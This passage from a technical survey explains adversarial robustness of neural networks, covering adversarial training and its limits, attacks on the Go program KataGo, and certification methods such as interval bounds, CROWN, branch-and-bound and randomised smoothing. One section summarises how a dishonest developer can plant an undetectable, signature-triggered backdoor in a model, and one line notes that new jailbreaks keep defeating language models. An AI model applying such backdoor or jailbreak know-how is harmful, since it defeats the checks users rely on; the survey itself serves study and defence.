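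Few-pixel attacks make the problem worse. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step attacks that could change 20 pixels. The network correctly classified 77.5 percent of clean images and 90.4 percent of images attacked as in training. Its accuracy was zero against a combination of sparse PGD and Sparse-RS. The one-step attack had changed the wrong pixels, so remedies that adjust the size of the change did little. Even training on 20-step attacks failed unless each attack stopped as soon as it fooled the network.

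Zhong and colleagues repaired one-step training by smoothing the loss, mainly with soft labels, which spread some probability over several classes. Accuracy under the combined attack rose to 63.0 percent. Twenty-step training with similar additions reached 65.5 percent but took more than six times as long. These figures measure accuracy only against the attacks tested, and a newer attack has already lowered the score of a similar network.

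### How close PGD comes

PGD is a much better search than a single step, and there is evidence that it comes close to the true maximum of the loss. When Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts, it reached separate local maxima with nearly equal loss. They argued that resistance to every gradient-based attack would be valuable in the same way as modern cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing power.

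However, random restarts are a weak way to rule out a rare peak. If one starting point in a million leads to it, 100,000 random starts will miss it about 90 percent of the time. Attacks that don't follow the gradient may still find it.

Exact solvers provide a more direct test because they find every vulnerable image. Tjeng and colleagues compared an exact solver with PGD on MNIST networks small enough for the solver to finish. The errors in the table include images that the network got wrong without an attack.

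| Network | Budget | Errors found by PGD | All errors | Share PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, 400 ReLUs | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 7% |
| Trained to be provable, 4,804 ReLUs | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 6% |
| Same design | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 11% |
| Same design | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 12% |
| Same design | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 20% |

The error rate measured with PGD was close to the true rate at the smallest perturbation limit, but PGD missed a fifth of the errors at the largest. It was most likely to miss images whose nearest adversarial example was just within the limit.

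This is good evidence that PGD training made the first network robust on most images, but the other rows are for networks trained to make proofs easy, not adversarially trained ones. When Tjeng and colleagues applied adversarial training to the 4,804-ReLU design, the solver took nearly 40 times as long per image and ran out of time on some. PGD found errors on 4.10 percent of images for that network, while the true error rate is between 4.21 and 7.21 percent. The networks that permit an exact comparison may therefore be the ones on which PGD comes closest to finding all the errors.

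### Low loss and right answers

Even if the search for attacks were perfect, training would measure the average loss over many images, while robustness depends on whether the model classifies each one correctly. As explained earlier, a wrong answer means a loss of at least 0.69. If the average worst-case loss were 0.07, at most about 10 percent of the training images could have an adversarial example. An average of 0.69 or more would set no limit. Because PGD may miss the true maximum, the loss recorded in training can also be lower than the worst-case loss, so a recorded average of 0.07 doesn't guarantee even the 10 percent limit.

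A high loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with ten classes. One perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.11, one other class with 0.09 and the remaining eight with 0.10 each, so the answer is still right, but the loss is 2.2. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, which makes the answer wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attack that maximises the loss selects the first perturbation, and the network then trains on an image it already classifies correctly instead of the one it gets wrong.

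In the standard min-max objective, the attacker and the defender compete over one number, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Robey and colleagues argue that they need different objectives. The defender should still minimise cross-entropy, because a low enough cross-entropy ensures a right answer. The attacker should minimise the margin. If the smallest margin over every allowed perturbation is negative, an adversarial example exists, and if it is positive, none does. Their attack, BETA (short for "best targeted attack"), works like this:

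1. For each wrong class, take gradient steps that raise that class's score relative to the correct one, returning to the allowed set after each step.
2. Compare the results for all the wrong classes, and keep the perturbation with the lowest margin.

On CIFAR-10 this means nine searches per image. BETA adversarial training then updates the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the perturbed image.

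Correcting the objective doesn't make the search any easier, because the result about the margin requires finding the margin's true minimum, which is as hard as finding the true maximum of the loss. The correction also didn't raise robustness much. A ResNet-18 trained with ten-step BETA kept 44.3 percent accuracy under APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, compared with 44.4 percent for ordinary PGD training, with each method measured at its best point in training. The mismatch between loss and error is therefore a real gap in the argument for a guarantee, but probably not the main reason adversarially trained networks still fail on so many images.

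Adversarial training has less theoretical support than ordinary classification, where minimising cross-entropy also minimises the error rate under suitable conditions. According to Robey and colleagues, researchers disagree about whether any convex (bowl-shaped) loss has this property under attack, even for linear classifiers.

### From training images to new ones

A network could withstand every attack on its 50,000 training images and still fail on a new image. In ordinary training, continuing for longer often does little harm to test accuracy, but Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that it does harm robustness in adversarial training. Accuracy on attacked test images peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls, although the network keeps improving on attacked training images. They found this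 effect, called robust overfitting, on several datasets, and stopping at the peak matched the gains reported for newer training methods.

Robey and colleagues measured the drop on CIFAR-10 by testing each network at its best point during training, chosen with separate validation images, and again at the end. MART, shown in the table, is another variant of adversarial training.

| Training method | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, end | APGD, best | APGD, end |
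|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 45.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| TRADES | 47.8% | 42.9% | 43.3% | 41.3% |
| MART | 48.4% | 41.6% | 45.0% | 42.9% |
| BETA, ten steps | 45.2% | 45.0% | 44.3% | 44.1% |

Clean accuracy under PGD training fell by only half a point over the same period, so a developer who tracked only clean accuracy would miss the problem. The size of the drop in robust accuracy is uncertain, because it is about two points when measured with APGD but five to seven with ordinary PGD. APGD should be the stronger attack, but it succeeded on fewer images than ordinary PGD did against the final PGD- and MART-trained networks.

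Training with BETA avoids robust overfitting, and Robey and colleagues conclude from this that the mismatched objective causes it. Their results are consistent with that conclusion, but BETA changes the attacks as well as the objective, and a shortage of data is another plausible cause.

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can require much more data than accuracy in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). In their model, the two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points whose centres are opposite each other. For example, suppose an input has 10,000 values, and each value averages 1 or −1, depending on the class, with random noise of standard deviation 5. To estimate the difference between the classes, the learner reverses the sign of the training examples from the second class, then averages all the examples. It uses the result as the weights of a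 linear classifier.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy when each value may change by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | almost 0% |
| 5 | almost 100% | about 57% |
| 10 | almost 100% | over 99% |

One training example is enough for accuracy on clean inputs because the errors in the 10,000 weights mostly cancel out on a new input. An attacker can exploit all of these errors at once, as in the earlier linear example. The damage is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and with a single training example, noise makes that sum about four times larger than it should be. Averaging more examples reduces the noise.

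The theorem covers every possible learning method. At the highest noise level where one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy at any d, the number of input values, the number of examples needed for robustness grows at least in proportion to ε²√d / log d. Photographs don't follow the bell-shaped distributions the theorem assumes, so the formula can't be used to calculate how many images CIFAR-10 would need. The theorem shows that a large gap between clean and robust accuracy on new data can arise even when nothing is wrong with the search or the loss. The gains from hundreds of millions of synthetic images fit this explanation, but more data improves average performance without guaranteeing a correct result on the next image.

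### Attacks outside the training budget

All of this assumes that attackers stay within the limit used in training, which they have no reason to do. The simplest way to exceed this limit is to make a larger change of the same kind. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at an l-infinity budget of 0.3, should be expected to perform poorly above that budget. Retraining with larger budgets did not succeed. Some limit is inevitable, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell the resulting images apart.

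A network trained against one kind of change can fail against another, even when people can easily recognize the changed picture. Among the nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, one of the strongest has a tested robust accuracy of 67.3 percent at 8/255. Its accuracy fell to 3.1 percent under the GRS attack, which could instead change 20 pixels freely. A network of the same design trained against l2 attacks scores 83.7 percent on RobustBench at an l2 budget of 0.5, but its accuracy fell to 7.5 percent when 20 pixels were changed.

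The training sets of attacks simply don't contain such changes. Turning 20 black pixels white is a change of length 7.7, more than 15 times the l2 budget, and it is far outside the l-infinity budget too. Still, some robustness does carry over when only a few pixels change. The next table gives the accuracy left by the combination of sparse PGD and Sparse-RS:

| Pixels changed | Ordinary training | Trained against l-infinity attacks | Trained against l2 attacks |
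|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7% | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 23.6% | 31.3% |
| 20 | not tested | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| 30 | not tested | 0.7% | 0.0% |

With five pixels changed, both adversarially trained networks are far more accurate than the ordinary one, although neither was trained on few-pixel attacks. With 30 pixels changed, about 3 percent of the image, they have almost no accuracy left. On ImageNet, one transformer trained against l-infinity attacks had 26.4 percent accuracy under GRS with 50 pixels changed, compared with 3.3 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. The two networks also differ in design, so training may not account for the whole difference.

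One response is to train on several kinds of attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* did this for l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks (l1 measures the sum of the absolute changes to all the values). At each step of the search for an attack, the method computes all three kinds of move and takes the one that raises the loss most. The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 47.0 percent of images correctly when the attacker could use any of the three. This improves on training against one kind alone, but it still leaves out other kinds of attack.

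Wider tests are less encouraging. Talluri reports that in MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues tested 16 networks against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Average accuracy across attacks had improved, but when the attacker could choose the most damaging attack and strength, accuracy fell below random guessing. The severity of this result depends on the highest strengths tested, since a strong enough attack can destroy the picture itself. Dai and colleagues later trained networks continually on new attacks, using more than 100 combinations, and the networks retained much of their resistance to earlier ones. As Talluri points out, such training does not guarantee resistance to a type of attack the network never saw in training.

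### Retrained Go programs

In Go, researchers don't have to decide which changes an attacker may make, because the rules define every legal move and determine the winner. This should make KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, a favourable case for adversarial training. Earlier research found that a much weaker program could beat KataGo by luring it into a position where a group of stones forms a ring, which KataGo misjudges.

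In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested whether training could remove the weakness. KataGo's developers had already added positions from this attack to its training. The team trained another version in repeated rounds, each time finding a new attacker and training KataGo against it. Both defences worked against the attacks used in their training. But newly trained attackers won 91 percent of games against the developers' version and 81 percent against the team's. A third program, built on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, lost 78 percent of its games to another new attacker.

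Most of the successful attacks were legal variations on the same ring-shaped trap. The retrained Go programs had learned to handle particular versions of the trap without learning to judge such positions in general. This is strong evidence that training on many attacks does not necessarily protect against similar ones, at least with the amounts of training used. The result may not carry over to image classifiers, which don't plan over many moves as Go programs do.

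Language models have a similar problem, because training them to refuse known jailbreaks does not stop people from finding new ones.

### Weaknesses that no efficient test can find

In all these cases, a better attack eventually exposed the weakness. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that better attacks do not always expose a weakness. They consider a dishonest developer who trains a network for someone else and plants a backdoor, so that a slight, secretly chosen change to almost any input flips the answer.

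The paper's most general construction uses a digital signature, which proves that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The altered network reads part of the input's fine detail as a message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the network changes its answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the unaltered network. The developer can sign any image by adjusting small details, but anyone else would have to forge a signature. A tester who can only submit inputs and see outputs therefore cannot find, in any feasible amount of time, even one input on which the two networks differ.

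This proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also doesn't cover a tester who can inspect the weights and might notice the machinery that checks the signature. A more specialised construction covers that case for a training method that draws random features and then learns only how to combine them. The developer draws the features from a slightly altered distribution. Distinguishing it from the unaltered one is as hard as solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which the proof assumes is infeasible. Under that assumption, even a tester with the weights and the training data could not detect the backdoor.

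Goldwasser and colleagues show that a classifier can be indistinguishable from a robust one and yet have an adversarial example near every input. The backdoors in their proofs are planted deliberately, and nothing in the proofs suggests that ordinary adversarial training creates one by accident. But their result means that a network isn't necessarily robust just because many competent testers have failed to break it.

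The result also limits robustness proofs. A network cannot be validly certified on an image that has an adversarial example within the budget, so the backdoored network would fail certification there. If a fast method could certify the honest network on the same images, the difference would expose the backdoor. Where a backdoor is undetectable even to someone with the weights, no fast method can certify the honest network either, even if that network is perfectly robust. A developer who wants a certificate therefore has to choose a network and a training method that make a proof possible.

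## How robustness can be proved

A certificate is a proof that a network's answer stays the same for every allowed change to an image. A failed attack does not prove this, even if the attack was long. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a handwritten 8 that a small network still classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD with 10 restarts. An exhaustive search under the same limit on the size of the change found one that made the network answer 2.

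Most proofs find a number that the margin cannot fall below anywhere in the allowed set. If this lower bound is positive, the image is safe.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an image and an allowed set. It returns a proof that the image is safe, an adversarial example, or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never reports an image as safe when an adversarial example exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer.

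Soundness makes a certificate trustworthy, but a program that returned "unknown" for every image would be sound and still useless. A program's completeness determines how many of the safe images it can certify.

Incomplete verifiers replace the set of outputs that the network can produce with a larger, simpler set. If every output in the larger set gives the right answer, the image is safe. If some give a wrong answer, the verifier cannot determine whether the network can produce them. Complete verifiers work with the exact set, which takes much longer. As Tjeng and colleagues point out, a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some images undecided, but a longer limit lets it settle more of them.

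The following network is small enough to check by hand. The image has two pixel values, both 0.5, and the budget is 0.1, so each value can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The network has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

margin = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂

At least one hidden unit is always zero, and the other equals the difference between the two pixel values. That difference reaches its maximum of 0.2 at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The smallest margin is therefore 0.1, so the image is safe.

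### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation calculates a range for every unit, one layer at a time:

1. Start with the range of each pixel value, here 0.4 to 0.6. Its centre is 0.5 and its radius is 0.1.
2. For each weighted sum, apply the weights to the centres and the absolute weights to the radii. For x₁ − x₂, the centre is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the radius is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the range is −0.2 to 0.2. The range for x₂ − x₁ is the same.
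3. Apply the ReLU to both ends of each range. Both hidden units then range from 0 to 0.2.
4. Compute the lowest possible margin, which is 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1.

The bound is negative, so the verifier returns "unknown" even though the image is safe. The bound is calculated as if both hidden units could reach 0.2 at once, because the ranges don't include the fact that the units depend on the same pixels. In a deep network, this kind of error can grow with every layer.

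The calculation takes only about as much computation as running the network twice. Gowal and colleagues also tighten the bound by computing the margin directly from the last hidden layer. Suppose the correct class in the example scores 0.3 + h₁ and the other class scores 2h₁ + h₂, which gives the same margin as before. Bounding the two scores separately gives a lower bound of 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 on the margin. Subtracting the formulas first cancels one h₁ and raises the bound to −0.1.

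### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the pixels. CROWN, a method from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Let z be the input to a ReLU, with a range from l to u. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the ReLU is already a straight line there. If it includes both signs, the unit is called unstable, and CROWN uses

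αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α is a number from 0 to 1. In the example, l is −0.2 and u is 0.2 for both units, so

h₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1

h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1

When the verifier subtracts both upper lines from 0.3, the pixel terms cancel and leave 0.1. This is the true minimum, so CROWN proves that the image is safe.

In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the margin, one layer at a time. It replaces each ReLU with its upper line if increasing that unit's output lowers the margin, and with its lower line otherwise. This continues until only a linear function of the pixel values remains. A single step, as in the fast gradient sign method, then minimises that function exactly. The 2018 version could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

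A small change to the example makes CROWN fail. Let the margin be

0.12 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.1)

The true minimum is 0.02. CROWN's usual rule sets α to 0 when a unit's range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and to 1 otherwise. The second ReLU's range is −0.3 to 0.1, so α is 0 and the bound is −0.08.

A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts α by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Every value of α from 0 to 1 gives a valid line, so a poor choice can make the bound looser but never unsound. Here the best value is 0.5, which raises the bound to −0.03. That is still negative, so choosing better lines is not enough to complete the proof.

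### Exact solving

An exact solver describes the ReLUs without approximation. Tjeng and colleagues use mixed-integer programming, which minimises a linear function when some of the variables must be whole numbers. For each unstable ReLU with input z and output h, they add a variable a that is either 0 or 1, and four conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a is 1, these conditions force h to equal z. If a is 0, they force h to be 0 and z to be at most 0. The original two-unit example therefore has four combinations to check:

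| a₁ | a₂ | What the conditions require | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | x₁ ≥ x₂ | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | x₂ ≥ x₁ | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | x₁ = x₂ | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | x₁ = x₂ | 0.3 |

The smallest margin overall is exactly 0.1. If it were negative, the solver would also return the pixel values that produce it, and these would be an adversarial example.

Each unstable ReLU doubles the number of combinations, so it helps to prove that as many units as possible are stable. Tjeng and colleagues compute quick interval bounds first and use a slower, tighter method only for the units that still seem unstable. On an MNIST network trained to be provable, their solver took 3.5 seconds per image on average. It took 58 seconds when the bounds were not restricted to the allowed set around each image. They also solved networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, although most of those units were stable.

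### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound combines quick bounds with a gradual search through the cases:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole allowed set. If it is positive, stop, because the image is safe.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and split the set into a branch where its input is at least zero and a branch where it is negative.
3. Compute a new bound for each branch, and discard any branch whose bound is positive.
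4. Keep splitting the remaining branches until none are left, an adversarial example turns up or time runs out.

In the two-unit example, one split is enough even with interval bounds. Where x₁ − x₂ is at least zero, h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The other branch gives the same bound by symmetry. Interval bounds alone miss that the two units cannot both be large, and the split restores this fact.

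One split also solves the example that α-CROWN could not, because each branch can use different lines. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, the first ReLU is zero and the margin is at least 0.12. If it is positive, the first ReLU equals x₁ − x₂, and setting α to 1 for the other ReLU gives a margin of at least 0.02.

A verifier can also split the input ranges. Halving both ranges in the two-unit example gives four smaller squares, and interval bounds prove a margin of 0.1 on each. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains this approach for control systems, which often have few inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, halving every range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so splitting ReLUs is usually more practical.

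When a verifier splits a ReLU, ordinary bound propagation cannot make full use of each branch's condition. Suppose that, in the branch where x₁ − x₂ is at least zero, the lower bound on the margin is 0.05 + (x₁ − x₂). CROWN minimises this over the whole square, including the part outside the branch, and gets −0.15. Earlier verifiers avoided the problem with linear programming, which is slow and hard to run on graphics processors.

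Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found a faster solution in *Beta-CROWN*. Their method subtracts β(x₁ − x₂) from the bound, where β is any nonnegative number. Inside the branch, this can only lower the expression, so the bound remains valid there. With β at 1, the pixel terms cancel and the bound is 0.05 everywhere. The method adjusts β by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN adjusts α. On a standard CIFAR-10 benchmark, it was up to a thousand times faster than branch-and-bound with linear programming.

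The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods, trying α-CROWN first and splitting only if that fails. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), α,β-CROWN can bound thousands of branches at once on a graphics processor. In 2025 the verifier's developers added a step called Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a branch that cannot contain a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that this step more than halved both problem size and running time on one type of control problem.

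*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports how thirteen tools performed on problems from many fields, including image classification. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one, which discouraged guessing. α,β-CROWN came first, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples in the main track. Vibecheck came a close second, with 1,947 proofs and 1,161 counterexamples. It was "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote much of its code from plain-language instructions.

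Branch-and-bound can also prove robustness to attacks that change a limited number of pixels, as Deng, He and colleagues (2026) show in *FOCUSBRANCH*. All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that rounding errors can make a verifier wrongly report an image as safe.

### Certified training

A verifier may fail to prove that a network is robust, even when it is, because the verifier's bounds are too loose. Certified training makes robustness easier to prove by including these bounds in the training loss. It uses an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training uses the loss that an attack finds.

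Gowal and colleagues compute this number from interval bounds. They set the correct class's score to its lower bound and every other class's score to its upper bound, then take the cross-entropy of these worst-case scores. If the result is below 0.69, the image is safe. Training minimises a weighted average of this loss and the ordinary loss on the clean image. The budget starts at zero and rises slowly, because starting with the full budget makes training unstable.

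In the two-unit example, let the margin be 0.3 − w(h₁ + h₂), where the weight w is currently 1. The image is safe as long as w is below 1.5, but interval bounds can prove this only if w is below 0.75. Certified training therefore pushes w down even though the image was already safe. This may reduce accuracy if the hidden units help to classify other images. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for larger networks. It derives the conditions on the weights that make interval bounds exact and finds that they strongly restrict the network.

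Even so, the method worked better than more elaborate ones. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, Gowal and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy from 80.7 to 92.0 percent. The network had learned weights for which the crude bounds were fairly accurate.

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with five kinds of bound and found that tighter bounds were a worse choice for training, even though they restrict the network less. The tightness column shows how much each method could prove about an ordinarily trained network, with higher values meaning tighter bounds.

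| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN for the last layer, intervals elsewhere | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues prove that if training found the best possible weights, a bounding method that is always at least as tight as another would do at least as well. The difficulty must therefore lie in finding those weights, and they identify two causes.

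One problem with training on tighter bounds is that some of them jump. Suppose the input to an unstable ReLU ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. CROWN's rule uses zero as the lower line, so the unit's lower bound is 0. If a tiny weight update raises the top of the range to 0.201, the rule switches to the line z, where z is the input, and the lower bound drops to −0.2. The gradient does not reflect this jump. The other problem is sensitivity: small changes to the weights alter the shape of the loss too much for gradient steps to be reliable. Interval bounds have neither problem. The researchers tried to repair the tighter bounds, but fixing one property often made another worse.

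Newer methods combine interval bounds with attacks. SABR uses PGD to find a damaging point in the allowed set, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the PGD loss. Neither method's training loss is an upper limit on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust, and a complete verifier has to check the trained network.

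It is hard to say how much these methods have improved on the original. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, found that earlier comparisons used different training schedules and poorly tuned settings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned each method across the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. They found that recent gains were smaller than published results had suggested, especially at larger budgets. SABR was generally best for high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP for strong certificates.

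Some proofs remain hard even after certified training. One benchmark in the 2026 competition used six networks trained with MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet. Its designers deliberately included hard cases, and α,β-CROWN had failed to settle 18 of the 60 cases in 1,000 seconds.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Another way to make proofs easy is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant, the measure of smoothness described earlier. If L is the constant for the margin in l2 distance, the image is safe within a certified radius of

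margin / L

When L limits the change in the whole list of scores, the formula needs an extra factor of √2 in the denominator, because the margin depends on two scores that can move in opposite directions.

In the two-unit example, the margin on the original image is 0.3. The difference x₁ − x₂ changes by at most √2 per unit of distance, so L is 1.41 and the radius is 0.3/1.41 = 0.21. The corners of the allowed square are 0.14 from the original image, which is within the radius, so this method also proves that the image is safe.

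Computing L exactly is infeasible for a large network. *LiST* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, and that multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound instead. In the example, the first layer has a constant of 2, the ReLUs 1 and the last layer 1.41, so the product is 2.83. The radius falls to 0.11, which is too small to cover the corners. The product is twice the true constant because multiplying the constants amounts to assuming that the input direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

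Researchers therefore design networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the product is also at most 1. Many use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. This keeps the network's actual stretching closer to the bound given by the product. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) explains that such a network provides a certificate with a single forward pass. A verifier that uses branch-and-bound may need thousands of bound calculations for one image.

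The restriction also limits what the network can learn. *LiST* argues that fixing the constant at 1 often prevents the large margins that certificates need, so it incorporates the constant into the training method. Multiplying all the scores by 10 would not by itself increase the radius, because it multiplies both the margin and L by 10. But it changes the training loss, so it can affect which weights the network learns.

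These networks were small until *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) trained versions with one to two billion weights. It replaced convolutions, whose Lipschitz constants are hard to control, with simple shifts of the feature maps, and used an update rule that keeps the weight matrices orthogonal. On ImageNet, its networks improved certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1 by up to 8 points over earlier networks of this kind.

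### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's weights or design. It builds a new classifier that makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on every copy and returns the most frequent answer. The robustness certificate applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much robustness this provides. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. If the network gives the most frequent class with probability p, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an l2 radius of

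R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, as before. With σ at 0.5 and p at 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. When the probability of the second most frequent class is also known, a slightly more general formula can give a larger radius.

Suppose the network answers "cat" for 99 percent of the noisy copies of an image. An attacker who moves the image also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary directly in the path of the move. This boundary must be 2.33σ from the cloud's centre, because 1 percent of the cloud lies beyond it. If the attacker moves the image by σ, the boundary is only 1.33σ away, and the share of "cat" answers falls to about 91 percent. The share reaches 50 percent only when the image has moved by 2.33σ, so any shorter move leaves "cat" with a majority.

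The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it works for networks far too large for other verifiers. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone cannot justify a larger radius, because the network might have such a flat boundary.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on a statistical test:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and choose the most frequent class as the candidate.
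2. Classify a new set of noisy copies, such as 100,000, and count how often the candidate appears.
3. From this count, calculate a lower limit on p that holds with, for example, 99.9 percent confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, use it in the formula for the radius. Otherwise, give no certificate.

With σ at 0.5, if the candidate appears in 99,100 of 100,000 copies, the lower limit on p is about 0.99 and the radius is 1.16. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the limit is only 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 1.9. The certificate is slightly weaker than a proof from a verifier, because there is up to a one in 1,000 chance that the sample was misleading.

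The formula can also be applied to the two-unit example. With σ at 0.1, the network classifies 96.6 percent of noisy copies correctly, which gives a radius of 0.18. This radius covers the whole allowed square, whose corners are 0.14 from its center.

A fixed l2 radius covers smaller l-infinity changes as the number of input values grows. On CIFAR-10, an l-infinity change of 8/255 can have an l2 length of 1.74, so a radius of 1.16 does not cover every such change. To cover them all, the network would have to give the same answer on about 99.97 percent of noisy copies instead of 99 percent. A radius of 1.16 covers only l-infinity changes of up to about 5/255. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, it covers less than 1/255. A smoothing certificate therefore gives a much stronger guarantee against l2 attacks than against l-infinity attacks.

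### Removing the noise before classifying

Smoothing needs a network that can recognise very noisy images. When σ is 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise is half the full range of a pixel value, and an ordinary classifier does poorly on such images. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images and certified 49 percent accuracy on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.5. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs.

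Denoised smoothing instead removes the noise with a separate network and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise of many different strengths. For each noisy copy, their method works as follows:

1. Find the stage of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ.
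2. Rescale the noisy image to the brightness that the model expects at that stage.
3. Ask the model for its estimate of the clean image, in a single step.
4. Classify the estimate.

Diffusion models usually remove noise gradually over hundreds of steps, but here removing it in one step was both faster and more accurate. The researchers suggest that the gradual process adds details that weren't in the original picture and can lose information that was. Using a public diffusion model and a public classifier, without retraining either, they certified 71 percent accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57 percent for the best earlier method. At a radius of 3, however, they certified 13 percent, compared with the earlier best of 23 percent, so the advantage disappears when the noise is strong enough to destroy most of the picture.

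Smoothing certifies only the radius that the theorem supports for the measured votes, so a better attack cannot overturn the result, whereas later attacks broke diffusion purification. However, smoothing takes a lot of computing time. At the speed Carlini and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, classifying 100,000 noisy copies of one image takes about two minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

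Denoised images still differ slightly from clean ones, so *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) fine-tunes the classifier with an adversarial objective to handle the difference. A higher noise level allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the image, so no single level suits every image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) therefore varies the level between images. This choice needs care because the proof assumes that the noise level σ stays the same when an attacker changes the image.

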